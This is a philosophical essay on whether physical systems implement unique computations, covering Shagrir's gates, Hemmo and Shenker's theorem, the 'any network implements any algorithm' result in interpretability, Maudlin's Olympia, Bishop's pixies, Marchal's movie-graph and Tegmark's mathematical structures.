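Shagrir builds larger systems from gates of this kind. He accepts that Chalmers's conditions exclude rocks, but argues that they allow one system to have several minds. He uses two types of gate, both with low, middle and high voltages. Gate S outputs the lower of its two inputs. Gate P outputs high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise.

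If only high counts as 1, both gates compute AND. If middle counts as 1 too, S still computes AND, but P computes OR. A chain of gates in the order S, P, S, P therefore computes AND, AND, AND, AND under the first grouping and AND, OR, AND, OR under the second. Swapping 0 and 1 throughout the first series would give four ORs, so the two series are different computations rather than relabelings of the same one.

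Shagrir concludes that the laws of nature allow a machine that runs two equally complex programs at once, each sufficient for a mind. The machine could also run the same program twice, in different states. For example, if both inputs to gate S are at 3 volts, which is in the middle range, the gate computes "0 and 0 gives 0" under one grouping and "1 and 1 gives 1" under the other. One of the machine's minds might see a red ball while the other sees a blue one, and neither need be aware of the other.

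He admits that he has no proof, and three voltage levels don't allow every combination. He describes a gate supposed to be both "exclusive or" and NAND (which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1). But the gate outputs 1 for two inputs of 3 volts and 0 for two inputs of 7 volts, although both pairs count as 1, 1 under the grouping for NAND. A fourth level solves the problem, because four levels can encode two separate bits, and a gate can then apply any rule to each bit.

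This solution makes the result less surprising, however, because a machine whose wires each carry two independent bits is two computers that share their wiring. Chalmers accepts that one piece of matter could have two minds, for instance if a powerful future computer ran two AI programs at once. Shagrir thinks this concession makes computational sufficiency less plausible, partly because the additional minds would be deluded and would have no effect on anything. If a robot's arms respond only to the difference between middle and high voltages, a mind that depends on the difference between low and middle voltages may believe it is moving the arms when it isn't. This is strange but not contradictory, and the construction gives no reason to think that human brains work this way.

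### Hemmo and Shenker's theorem

Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, argue that the problem comes from physics itself. Their theorem is that some computing systems perform more than one computation during the same physical process. It is weaker than Putnam's, and they consider it uncontroversial.

Hemmo and Shenker make their argument using statistical mechanics, which connects the behaviour of particles with properties such as temperature. A microstate is the exact condition of a system, down to every particle. A macrostate is a set of microstates that share some feature. A thermometer sorts microstates by temperature and a voltmeter by voltage, and there are infinitely many other ways to sort them. For Hemmo and Shenker, a system implements a computation only if the way its microstates change matches the way we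 sort them. But each microstate belongs to many macrostates at once, and nothing in the physics makes one sorting the right one.

An obvious reply is that a system's surroundings choose. A laptop's screen and its user respond to some of its physical features and not to others, which seems to explain why it is running a word processor and not some other program. Hemmo and Shenker answer with a regress:

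1. The user is a physical system too, and has many features of their own.
2. Different features of the user interact with different features of the laptop. For example, electromagnetic forces connect one pair of features, and gravity connects another.
3. To say that the first pair determines the computation, we need a reason to prefer one feature of the user over the others.
4. If we bring in another observer to supply the reason, the same question arises about that observer.

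They apply this to the suggestion that muscles determine which computation the brain is running, since nerve signals make muscles contract. They say that what we call behaviour is only one way of sorting the body's states, and that relying on it brings back the behaviourism Putnam warned about.

They think only an identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of physical state, can stop the regress. On this theory, one of the brain's many physical features is identical with what the person is experiencing, and that feature also explains why the person sees the laptop as running a word processor. We can still describe the brain as computing when that is convenient, but the description no longer explains why the brain has a mind. They also conclude that physically different kinds of state can't be the same kind of mental state, though most functionalists believe they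 can.

The regress is a good argument against anyone who thinks that the surroundings alone determine a single computation. It is a weaker argument for the identity theory. Hemmo and Shenker stop the regress by proposing that one feature is identical with experience, but a functionalist can propose instead that a certain computational pattern is identical with experience, whichever macrostates carry it. Hemmo and Shenker could answer that several sets of macrostates may carry such patterns at once, which would give the functionalist too many minds. But their modest theorem shows only that some systems run more than one computation. It doesn't show that a brain carries several such patterns, and a second computation need not be of a kind that produces a mind. They get many more computations from the simple mapping account, which they adopt as a working hypothesis but most functionalists now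 reject.

They also treat every way of grouping microstates as equally real, but most groupings give no reliable rule for what comes next, as when we grouped the gate's lowest and highest voltages together. Chalmers's conditions exclude such groupings, whether or not they are real.

### Content and labelling schemes

Shagrir chooses differently, by distinguishing implementing from computing, as Papayannopoulos and colleagues explain. The gate with three ranges of voltage *implements* both "exclusive or" and OR, but it usually *computes* only one of them, depending on what its states represent. Suppose its inputs come from smoke detectors in two rooms, and each detector sends 4 volts or more when it detects smoke. The gate then computes OR, because its output indicates whether there is smoke in at least one room.

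This explains why an engineer would call the gate an OR gate, but it doesn't solve the problem of two minds. Computational sufficiency is a thesis about what a system implements, and the gate still implements the other pattern. We could revise the thesis so that only computations with the right content produce minds, but then whether someone is in pain might depend on what their brain states represent, and so perhaps on their surroundings. The revised thesis would also risk the circularity that semantic accounts face.

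Curtis-Trudel sees less need to choose. He argues that a system has exactly one computational identity relative to a labelling scheme, which is a way of regarding the system as a computer. The gate computes only "exclusive or" if we count just 7–10 volts as 1, and only OR if we count 4 volts and above as 1. Explanations that mention the computation are safe as long as everyone uses the same scheme.

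That seems right for explaining what a gate does. For minds, the important question is whether a suitable scheme exists, not which one anyone uses. If a machine runs a program that suffices for a mind under one scheme, and a second such program under another, computational sufficiency implies that both minds exist.

### When any network implements any algorithm

Researchers who study artificial neural networks face a practical version of the problem, because these networks learn from examples and nobody writes down the steps they should follow. To find out which algorithm a network has learned, researchers look for parts of its internal activity that correspond to the algorithm's variables. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) explains that whether a network implements an algorithm is always relative to a particular alignment,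 a mapping between the network's variables and the algorithm's.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without limits on the mapping, any network implements any algorithm, provided that five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be put in a list, which may be infinite.
2. No two inputs produce the same activity in any layer of the network.
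3. Every output is reachable from some pattern of activity in each layer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron of its own, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
5. The network already gives the correct output for every input.

"Any algorithm" therefore means any algorithm for the task that the network performs. This closely resembles Chalmers's result about notebooks. A layer that meets the second condition responds differently to every input, so like the notebook, it keeps all the information about the input. Chalmers avoided the problem by requiring separate parts, which made the notebooks grow explosively. The theorem's proof, however, treats a neuron's activity as a real number with unlimited decimal places, which can store any amount of information without taking up more space. Real computers round their numbers,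 so they satisfy the theorem's conditions only approximately.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether a computer could find these mappings in practice. One task used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the person giving was named first or second, and answers with the other name. To test a mapping, the researchers replace the activity that supposedly records the result of this check with the corresponding activity from a sentence in which the first person named does the giving. If the mapping is right, the network should now answer "Kristi". The score is the percentage of tests in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

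They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Only the two largest models learned the task. Yet with a flexible enough mapping, the score was 100% for models of every size before any training, when their parameters were still random. On another task, which asks whether two pairs of objects are alike in that both pairs match or neither does, the score for an untrained network was over 80%.

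A random network can't determine who should receive the mango, so the mapping must have done that computation. The researchers had trained the mapping, itself a neural network, on a million examples. Copeland's objection to Searle's wall applies here, because something other than the random network had already done the computing.

Another test supports this explanation. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on different names, they could no longer match the algorithm to an untrained model with 410 million parameters, but the match to the fully trained version remained perfect. Simpler mappings, which can only rotate or reflect the space of possible activity, also did reasonably well on the trained model. But they found no principled way to decide how complex a mapping may be, and Millhouse's simplicity criterion has the same problem.

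*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts the theorem. It defines implementation broadly enough that these complicated mappings qualify, then argues that not every true statement about implementation is a good explanation. Suppose a circuit determines whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. It computes whether the left pair matches, and separately computes the final answer from all four objects, without ever checking the right pair on its own. However, we can tell whether the right pair matches from whether those two results agree, so under a suitable mapping the circuit also implements the algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results.

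Most people would hesitate to say that the circuit really uses that algorithm. The paper suggests this is because we usually want an explanation to help us predict what a system will do in new situations. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by checking each pair, we expect the child to manage arrows too, provided they can tell up from down. A mapping that fits only the cases we have already seen gives us no basis for such a prediction.

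This is a good answer for researchers, and the test with new names shows how they can apply it. It is less useful to a functionalist about minds. If a network performs its task correctly, then by the theorem a perfect mapping exists for every input, including those nobody has tried. Researchers may be unable to find this mapping from limited examples, but it is hard to see why that should affect whether the network has a mind. A functionalist therefore still needs a restriction on mappings that doesn't depend on what researchers can learn.

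### Which claims are in danger

A computer that runs several programs at once can still differ from a rock. The gate with three voltage ranges fits four tables out of sixteen, and we can find out which four by testing it. If every table fitted, as with Putnam's labels, we would learn nothing by testing. The theorem about neural networks is more worrying, but it still requires the network to perform the task, which a rock doesn't.

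Most ordinary explanations of computers also hold if the restrictions leave more than one computation. When we say that a laptop is slow because it uses selection sort, we have already decided which voltages count as 1. The explanation is still true if the laptop's circuits implement a different computation under another grouping of voltages.

Allowing one process to implement several computations may be a bigger problem for Landauer's principle in physics, which says that erasing one bit of information must increase entropy by at least *k* log 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. In *The physics of implementing logic*, Hemmo and Shenker (2019) object that a single process can implement both a computation that erases a bit and one that doesn't. The process produces the same amount of heat however we label it, so the principle needs to specify which computation sets the minimum. A defender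 might apply the principle to the physical states that the device can distinguish rather than to their labels, but then it would no longer be about computations as such.

The claim most at risk is that each brain has exactly one mind. Anyone who accepts computational sufficiency must allow for more than one mind if the brain runs more than one suitable program. The brain almost certainly runs several programs, suitable or not, because a system that implements a complicated automaton usually implements simpler ones too. For example, if we ignore a few tiny differences in how neurons fire, we get a slightly simpler program that might also be enough for a mind.

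A functionalist can reasonably say that these two programs belong to one mind described at two levels of detail, because each state of the simpler program is a group of states of the more complicated one. That answer doesn't work for "exclusive or" and OR in the three-range gate, because neither grouping is a less detailed version of the other. So the serious threat comes only from groupings that cut across each other and each produce a program that suffices for a mind. Nobody has shown that a human brain has two such groupings. Introspection couldn't rule them out, because each mind would be aware only of itself and would report that it was alone.

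## Whether states that are never used can make a difference

Chalmers excludes Putnam's rock by considering what the rock would have done in other circumstances. This test makes sense if we want to know what a machine can do, but it is awkward if running a program is supposed to produce experiences. Someone who has a toothache at 12:05 seems to have it because of what is happening in their brain at 12:05. But whether a machine is running a certain program at 12:05 depends partly on rows of its table that it isn't using, and so perhaps on parts that are doing nothing.

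Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, describes the difficulty as consciousness depending on activity while computation depends on structure. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had turned this difficulty into an argument against all computational theories of consciousness. He asks, "What is the laziest machine that can be conscious?" He doesn't rely on the feeling that odd materials can't have experiences, since he finds it just as incomprehensible that neurons could produce a toothache as that pulses of water in pipes could.

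### Klara and the water troughs

Suppose that some program gives a toothache to any machine that runs it on a certain tape. Maudlin imagines a clockwork Turing machine, Klara, that runs this program. Klara's tape is a row of water troughs, each storing one bit by being full or empty. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and can then fill or drain it.

A Turing machine usually moves back and forth along its tape. But if we know what happens on one particular run, we can rearrange the troughs so that Klara visits them from left to right, and give Klara a map of the changes. If the run returns to an earlier trough, we put a second trough at the later position and join the two with a pipe, so that filling or draining one does the same to the other.

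A much simpler machine can now make the same changes to the water. An arm with a hose travels from left to right. Where Klara would have drained a trough, the arm hits a rod that opens the drain. Where Klara would have left the water alone, a barrier keeps the hose from filling the trough. The first four steps might be these:

| Step | Trough | Water when the arm arrives | What the arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
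| 1 | First | Full | Drains it |
| 2 | Second | Empty | Leaves it empty |
| 3 | Third | Empty | Fills it |
| 4 | First again, through the pipe | Empty, because of step 1 | Fills it |

The arm doesn't respond to the water, and would make the same motions on any other tape. Maudlin concludes that it isn't running Klara's program, or any nontrivial program.

### Olympia

Maudlin then supplies what the arm lacks by building a copy of Klara for each step of the run. A block of wood between the copy's gears holds it in the state Klara would be in at that step. He also puts a float in each trough, with a latch that holds it at the expected water level until the arm passes. If the water is at that level, the float stays still when the latch opens. If it isn't, the float moves and pulls a chain, which removes the block from that step's copy of Klara. The copy takes over, and another chain stops the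 arm.

Maudlin calls the whole assembly Olympia. If the second trough in the table were full, the arm would stop there and the second copy of Klara would take over, as the program requires. Olympia therefore handles every possible tape correctly. We can say that Olympia is in a given state if a working copy of Klara is in that state, or if the arm is over the trough where Klara would have been in it. Every row of the program's table then holds, including the unused ones. Yet on the expected tape, the only events are the arm moving, the latches opening and the water rising or falling.

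*Re: Implementation*, a message to the "everything" mailing list, compares Olympia to a rock with a computer built around it. We label the rock's states to match one run of a conscious program, and the computer takes over if the inputs differ from that run's. The comparison is good because the arm's builder and the person who labels the rock both need a record of a run that has already happened. But Chalmers's counterfactual condition excludes only the rock without the computer. His rule about separate parts may not exclude Olympia either, since the troughs are separate and the copies of Klara can handle any pattern of full and empty troughs.

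### Three claims that conflict

Maudlin argues that the following claims can't all be true:

1. Running the right program on the right tape is enough for a toothache, whatever machine runs it.
2. Nothing has a toothache unless it is performing a nontrivial computation.
3. Experiences during a period depend only on the physical activity during that period, so if the activity is exactly the same, the experiences are too.

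To see the conflict, we run Olympia twice on the expected tape. Before the second run, we hang a thin piece of metal between the stopped gears of each copy of Klara, so that it doesn't touch them. If a float removed one of the wooden blocks, that copy's gears would jam against the metal. But no float moves, so the gears never touch it.

On the first run, Olympia is running the program, so by claim 1 it has a toothache. On the second run, it couldn't have responded properly to a different tape and is only carrying out the arm's fixed routine, so by claim 2 it has no toothache. But the activity is the same on both runs, so by claim 3 Olympia has a toothache on both or on neither.

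In another version, the chains slowly rust over many runs until they would break if a float pulled them. The toothache would have to stop at some point, although nothing about the arm, the floats or the water changes at that moment.

A computational theorist could say that the activity in the two runs isn't the same, because the runs would have differed from each other if the tape had been different. Maudlin answers with a pinball table. If we remove pins that the ball never comes near, the ball takes the same path for the same reasons, even though it would behave differently if launched in another direction. This is a convincing account of physical activity, but it doesn't show that experience depends only on activity, which is what claim 3 adds.

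Maudlin supports claim 3 with an example about brains. Suppose researchers record every neuron in someone's brain during two periods, and the recordings match exactly. They would surely infer that the person had the same experiences both times. But suppose that, between the recordings, somebody cut a connection that played no part in the brain's activity during either period. A computational theorist then has to admit that the person may have been unconscious the second time. The theorist can reply that losing one connection barely changes the brain's program, but somebody could cut all the unused connections. This case is harder to dismiss than Olympia, because nobody built the brain to imitate a single run.

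In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) report Klein's related point that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. This is weak evidence for claim 3, since an anaesthetic that changes what active neurons do also changes what the rest of the brain could do. To test the claim, we would have to disable only the silent neurons.

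### Deleting the unused branches

Bishop's argument about pixies also requires that unused states make no difference to experience. Bishop defends this in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002) by adapting Chalmers's own argument about replacing neurons a few at a time. Bishop imagines a robot, R1, that has experiences because of its program. R1 looks at a red square and repeatedly reports the colour. Because the square never changes, much of the program never runs.

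1. Find a point where the program could have gone two ways, and delete the way it didn't go.
2. Repeat this until the program is a single unbranching series of states. Call the result R2.
3. If R1 has a vivid experience of red and R2 has none, the experience must fade or disappear somewhere between them.
4. But each robot in the series differs from the one before only in lacking some states that neither of them enters.
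5. It is implausible that such a difference could affect experience, so R1 and R2 have the same experience.

If so, the pixies argument applies, and any ordinary object has R1's experiences too.

Bishop reports that Chalmers rejected the comparison in discussion. When we replace neurons with chips that work in the same way, the system still responds to its inputs, whereas R2 doesn't respond to them and "merely acts like a clockwork toy". Chalmers had already said that Maudlin's argument needs an in-depth treatment of its own.

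Bishop answers by supposing that R1's camera loses its link to the image memory while the memory holds a picture of a red square. R1 then reports red whatever is in front of it. But its program and the data it reads haven't changed, so its experience should be the same as before, like a hallucination of red. Bishop infers that a robot doesn't need to be sensitive to its input.

But the broken camera is a poor substitute for the deleted branches, because R1's program would still report green if somebody put a green square into the memory. Chalmers can say, as he does about people who are blind, deaf and paralysed, that we should move the system's boundary inward, but R2 has lost its sensitivity inside that boundary too.

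It also matters what we delete. Suppose the program tests whether the square is red, and goes to one instruction if it is and to another if it isn't. If we erase only the second instruction, the robot does exactly what it did before, but it isn't a clockwork toy, since it still tests for red and would break down if the square turned green. To get to R2, we have to remove the test too, which changes the robot's activity. A functionalist can reasonably say that the experience fades as the tests disappear. This reply doesn't work against Maudlin's argument, because the pieces of metal in Olympia don't change any of the activity.

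According to *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness*, Bishop concludes that Chalmers's kind of theory can't be physicalist, because two states could feel different while differing only in their counterfactual properties, which aren't physical. The paper rejects this conclusion. A good reason to reject it is that we can't change what a machine would do without changing something physical. Erasing an instruction, for example, alters a memory chip. Maudlin agrees that what a system would do depends on its whole physical state, but he objects to letting the inactive part of that state affect experience.

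### Counting only the parts that act

Klein tries to save the computational theory by redefining implementation in terms of dispositions, which are tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain conditions, as glass tends to break when hit. On his theory, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. Extra structure isn't required, so a system can implement a program running on some possible inputs but not on others.

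Suppose a calculator's multiplication circuits have burned out, and we use it to add 2 and 3. The calculator no longer implements its full program on Chalmers's definition, but on Klein's it can still be carrying out that program for this sum. Hardcastle makes a similar distinction in *Conscious Computations* when she objects that Maudlin misconceives the difference between an algorithm for computing a function and the actual computations.

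If idle parts don't matter, then neither do the pieces of metal between Olympia's gears, so either both of Olympia's runs count as running the program or neither does. If the arm alone counts as running the program on one tape, it seems that a mere recording could count too, which is the problem raised by Bishop's pixies. A better answer is that neither run counts, because Klara drains the first trough in response to the float detecting that it is full, whereas Olympia's arm would have hit the rod anyway. Olympia is then not a counterexample to claim 1, but we have to accept that a machine may not be running a program even if it would give the right result on every tape.

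One could object that Klara depends on unused possibilities too. If the first trough had been empty, some of Klara's gears would have turned differently, and we could hang a piece of metal where it would have stopped them. Klein's emphasis on *intrinsic* properties suggests the reply that a gear keeps its own tendency to turn when an obstacle is in its way, just as a glass stays fragile when wrapped in protective padding.

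Maudlin ends up close to this position. He thinks his argument leaves open the possibility that silicon and hydraulic brains are conscious, and that the right computational structure may be necessary for consciousness. But he adds that the physical activity itself must directly support the facts about what the system would have done. He regards this as a requirement beyond computation, while Klein builds a similar one into the definition of computation, a difference that is largely terminological for a theory of mind.

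### Marchal's movie

*Olympia's Beautiful and Profound Mind*, a summary of Maudlin's paper for other readers, notes that Marchal discovered the movie-graph argument independently in 1988. Marchal starts from what he calls mechanism, roughly the view that a suitable computer could replace a brain without any loss to the mind. In outline, the argument goes like this:

1. Part of a conscious computer breaks for a moment, but by luck a cosmic ray supplies exactly the signal that the part would have sent. Everything else continues as before, so it seems that the experience does too.
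2. The same could happen to any number of parts. Instead of relying on luck, we can film the circuit during one conscious episode and later project the film onto it, so that the light supplies each signal at the right moment.
3. In the end, the film supplies all the signals and the circuit does no work.
4. Showing a film isn't computing. If mechanism is true, the experience can't be due to the physical activity of the film and the broken circuit.
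5. The experience therefore belongs to the abstract computation, not to any physical activity.

A computational theorist has an easy reply to the film alone. Maudlin discusses a similar story by Arnold Zuboff, in which somebody separates the neurons of a brain and gives each one a cartridge that stimulates it at the right moments. Maudlin points out that the neurons no longer run the program, because each would fire whatever the others did. The same is true of a circuit driven by cosmic rays or projected light. To block this reply, Marchal needs Maudlin's idle machinery, which would take over if the circuit's proper behaviour ever differed from the film. With that machinery in place, the circuit meets the counterfactual condition while the film still causes all its activity.

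Maudlin and Marchal draw opposite conclusions from such cases. Maudlin is confident that experience depends on physical activity, so he gives up the claim that the right program is enough for experience. Marchal keeps that claim and denies that experience depends on physical activity. In *Mathematical Universe Hypothesis*, a 2018 mailing-list discussion, he wrote that "with mechanism, there is no physical universe", and that the physical world is only an appearance that arises within arithmetic. Moravec had reached a similar conclusion using a lookup table, which Marchal's argument doesn't need.

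### The premise that decides

Maudlin's claim 3 combines two ideas. One is that experience depends on something physical, and the other is that only the active part of the physical world matters. The positions differ over which of these to keep:

| Position | Does experience depend on something physical? | Does only activity matter? | Is running the right program enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maudlin | Yes | Yes | No |
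| Marchal | No | No | Yes |
| Idle parts matter | Yes | No | Yes |
| Klein | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a narrower definition of running it |

Marchal shows at most that physical *activity* can't make the difference between a computation and a film. Idle machinery is physical too, so it could make the difference. Someone who thinks that idle parts matter can therefore accept everything Marchal says about the film and still hold that computation needs a physical universe. *Re: Implementation* takes this view, and objects to both Maudlin and Marchal that two systems with the same physical activity need not perform the same computation.

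On the third view, a piece of metal that touches nothing could end a toothache. This is strange because a toothache doesn't seem to be a relation to something else, as being the key to a house is. If a locksmith replaces the lock on your front door, the key in your pocket immediately stops being the key to your house, although nothing has happened to the key. Campero and colleagues cite Fekete and Edelman's demand that anyone who makes experience depend on unrealised possibilities explain how it does so.

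The view has some independent support. Campero and colleagues note that integrated information theory counts inactive elements as part of what determines experience, although its supporters generally deny that running the right program is enough for experience. They also suggest that an inactive unit in an artificial network can carry information, just as a 0 in a list of numbers does. This is true only if the unit could have been active, so an unused possibility affects the information the rest of the network receives. Saying that it also affects what anyone feels is a further claim.

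## Whether the restrictions need a physical world to apply to

Suppose one of the restrictions on mappings works, so that a laptop runs its program and a rock doesn't. We still wouldn't know whether the laptop has to be in a physical universe to run the program. If we can apply the same restriction to purely mathematical objects, some of them may satisfy it, and Tegmark can say that they run programs just as a laptop does.

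### Mappings between two tables

Egri-Nagy (2016), in *Finite Computational Structures and Implementations*, argues that one mathematical model implements another in the same way that a machine implements a model. He describes a computation by a table that shows, for any two events, which single event has the same effect as both in succession. One table implements another if we can match their events so that combining matched events always gives matching results and no event stands for two different things.

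In an example from *The Algebraic View of Computation* (Egri-Nagy, 2017), the implemented table is the even-and-odd structure. The other table contains the four things a machine can do to a single bit: keep it, flip it, set it to 0 or set it to 1. We match "even" with "keep" and "odd" with "flip".

| Even and odd | Operations on a bit |
|---|---|
| even and even make even | keep, then keep, is the same as keep |
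| even and odd make odd | keep, then flip, is the same as flip |
| odd and even make odd | flip, then keep, is the same as flip |
| odd and odd make even | flip, then flip, is the same as keep |

Every row agrees. If we had matched "even" with "set to 0" and "odd" with "set to 1", the last two rows would have failed. For example, setting a bit to 1 twice is the same as setting it to 1 once, so odd and odd would make odd instead of even. The restriction therefore allows one mapping and rules out another, although neither table is physical. Egri-Nagy says that if physical systems are mathematical structures, as Tegmark thinks, then "we have nothing more to do".

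Simplicity is even easier to apply to mathematical objects. Millhouse compares mappings by program length, which we can measure for a rock only after somebody has described the rock in symbols. Aaronson's test of whether the waterfall saves us any work also compares abstract problems.

Chalmers's rule about separate parts is harder to apply to mathematical structures. It works against notebook systems only because they would be too big for the known universe, and a mathematical structure can be any size. If all structures exist, these notebook systems do too. Someone who believes this, unlike someone who believes in a single physical universe, therefore needs the extra clause about uniform mechanisms that Chalmers didn't know how to formulate.

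It is also unclear what the separate parts of a mathematical object are. In a physical two-digit binary counter, the digits are in different places, but the counter's table has only four states, and we can describe each state using two parts in several ways. For example, we could replace the left digit with 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they don't.

| Step | Left digit, right digit | Whether they differ, right digit |
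|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The same four states, in the same order, now count down instead of up. Nothing in the bare list favours either description. We can use the rule about separate parts only if the structure also includes a division into parts, as a structure with spatial relations might.

Other restrictions refer to people or history. Horsman and colleagues require a theory that somebody has tested, and some accounts of function appeal to design or natural selection. A small table contains no users or evolution, but if our whole universe is a mathematical structure, that structure contains both. These restrictions therefore require a rich structure, but it isn't obvious that the structure must be physical.

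McCabe, in *Universe creation on a computer*, does require a physical system. His example is a tornado, described by a solution to the equations of fluid flow whose variables refer to the air's pressure, velocity and density. He argues that a computer would contain a real tornado only if those variables referred to objective physical properties of its circuits. He thinks they don't, partly because groups of bits represent numbers only under an interpretation. But someone who believes that all mathematical structures exist can ask why pressure counts as a physical property rather than just a quantity in the structure we inhabit.

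### A row of cells

Causal restrictions seem to need more than a table, since they concern events and the laws that connect them. A cellular automaton is a good test because its cells change together, each according to its neighbours, yet we can define one without mentioning any machine.

Six cells form a ring, and each contains 0 or 1. At every step, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1, and otherwise becomes 0. The table below shows two histories whose starting values differ only in the fifth cell.

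| Moment | Fifth cell starts at 0 | Fifth cell starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 001000 | 001010 |
| 2 | 010100 | 010001 |
| 3 | 100010 | 001010 |
| 4 | 010100 | 010001 |

The rule gives each of the 2⁶ = 64 possible rows a successor, so mathematically it is a function, which we can write as a list of 64 pairs. The list includes the successor of 001010 even if we are interested only in the history that starts with 001000. The function therefore specifies what would have followed from any row, which is the information the counterfactual condition requires.

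Jacques Mallah, writing to the "everything" mailing list in July 1999, used a similar distinction to divide mathematical structures into those that compute and those that don't. He believed that all structures exist, but argued that a mere list of every memory unit's state at every moment runs no computation, because its states lack the proper causal relations. He said that a running Turing machine is also a mathematical structure, but is "qualitatively different" from such a list. On this view, the causal restriction applies within mathematics and excludes Moravec's lookup table.

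### Causation or only entailment

The rule and the row 001000 together entail that the next row is 010100. It is less clear that 001000 *causes* 010100.

The fact that entailment can run backwards is a weak reason for doubt. If a rule moves every value one cell to the left, we can work out the previous row as easily as the next one, but a row doesn't cause the one before it. Newton's laws also let us calculate where the planets were yesterday from where they are today, so someone who believes in a physical universe has to explain the direction of causation too.

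Another reason is that we can change a cell in a computer, whereas we can't change anything in a function, only look up a different row. But this difference, like the push of Alford's electric field, exists only inside a world, since nobody can change the whole universe from outside either.

A more serious difference is that only one of the 64 rows occurs at a given moment in a real computer, while all 64 have the same status in the function. Someone who believes that all mathematical structures exist can combine the function with a starting row, but there are 64 such combinations, and all of them exist. Every history then occurs in its own structure, and "occurs" means only "belongs to this history". Opponents can reasonably say that this leaves out what they meant by an event.

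Which restrictions apply to the automaton also depends on what causation is. The philosopher David Lewis thought that the world is "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, 2007). On such views, laws of nature summarise the patterns in the mosaic rather than produce them, so a mere list may contain laws. The history that starts with 001000 includes every combination of neighbours that a cell can have, and each combination always has the same result. We can therefore work out the rule and use it to say what would have happened if the fifth cell had been 1. If such regularities are enough for causation, the sort of list that Mallah rejects does run a computation, provided that it follows a simple rule.

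Other philosophers think that causes actively produce their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the view that this kind of causation requires individual objects, which supply an "active principle" of change. Similarly, Egri-Nagy says that abstract models in practice lack any "inherent dynamical force" to move them from one state to the next. Even a calculation on paper needs a person to carry it out. On this view, neither the list nor the function contains causes.

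Mallah therefore needs an intermediate position, in which a law must be more than a regularity but a mathematical rule is enough. He treats this as a matter of definition, but anyone who believes that causes produce their effects will reject his definition.

Klein's dispositional account is even harder to apply to mathematics, because it depends on the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. A cell in a mathematical structure has a place in the pattern but isn't made of any material.

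### Four things on a desk

A causal restriction also assumes that we already know which relation is causation. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, explains why we can't identify such a relation by its pattern alone. Copeland recognised Newman's objection to Russell in his own proof about Searle's wall.

Newman's example of a structure is a group of acquaintances. Suppose Ann knows Ben, Ben knows Cara, Cara knows Dan and Dan knows Ann, but Ann has never met Cara and Ben has never met Dan. We can represent the four people by dots on a circle and draw a line between two dots if the people they represent know each other. The dots and lines then have the same structure as the people and their acquaintance.

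A cup, a key, a coin and a pen on a desk can have the same circular structure as the four people. They have it under a relation R that holds between the cup and the key, the key and the coin, the coin and the pen, and the pen and the cup, and between no other pairs. There are six pairs of things on the desk, and a relation could include or omit each, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible relations, one for every pattern of acquaintance that four people could have. If we are told only that *some* relation gives the things this circular structure, we learn nothing except how many things there are.

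According to Newman, Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the world we don't perceive has the same form, because it means only that some relation gives that world a structure W. *Is Structure Not Enough* explains that this is a problem for Russell because we should need observation to learn about the external world, but his claim would leave us only the number of things in it to observe.

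Russell's defender could reply that R is a fictitious relation, just a list of pairs. Newman answered that real relations are almost as easy to find. For example, we may want a structure in which one of four objects is related to each of the other three, and those three are not related to one another. If we call the first object *a* and the others α, β and γ, the relation "has a name from a different alphabet" gives us this structure, and it is more than a list. This relation is trivial, so Russell's defender has to say that only important relations count. But if we know only which things two relations connect, we have no basis for calling one more important. Newman thought it absurd to make importance a basic feature of the world.

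### Putnam's problem one level down

Putnam grouped a rock's states to fit an automaton, but he didn't choose what causes what. With Newman's argument, we can choose the relations as well. Suppose we pair each of the 64 squares of a chessboard with one of the automaton's 64 rows, and say that one square "follows" another whenever its row is the successor of the other square's row. The chessboard now has the automaton's whole structure, including the successors of rows that never come up in a particular history.

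No square causes another to do anything, as anyone would object. But this objection relies on something about causation besides its pattern, because the relation "follows" has exactly the right pattern. A restriction on mappings therefore can't be purely structural, and must specify which relations the mapping has to preserve.

Boccardi (2008) argues in *Computational Externalism* that theories of meaning and theories of implementation share a problem. Almost anything satisfies a theory that requires only sameness of structure, but critics complain that theories with further conditions exclude too much. He thinks ordinary physical models avoid this problem because measurements connect their variables with the world. A thermometer, for instance, fixes which quantity the T in an equation stands for. No instrument does this for the states of a program, so Boccardi proposes using the meanings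 of a system's inputs and outputs instead.

Tegmark has a partial answer to Newman. Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of the objection. If we know only that suitable relations exist, we know only how many things there are, but we know a great deal more if we know a particular structure, including how its relations fit together. Tegmark's structures include their relations, so he counts the 64 squares with the relation "follows" as a different structure from the same squares with the relation "is next to".

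The difficulty arises again inside each structure, because we can use its basic relations to define others. Logicians can, for example, use addition and multiplication to define the relation between successive states of any computer program. If every definable relation counts, the whole numbers run every program, and arithmetic contains every mind that a program can produce. Marchal would welcome something like this, but it removes any difference between the programs a brain runs and the programs that exist anyway.

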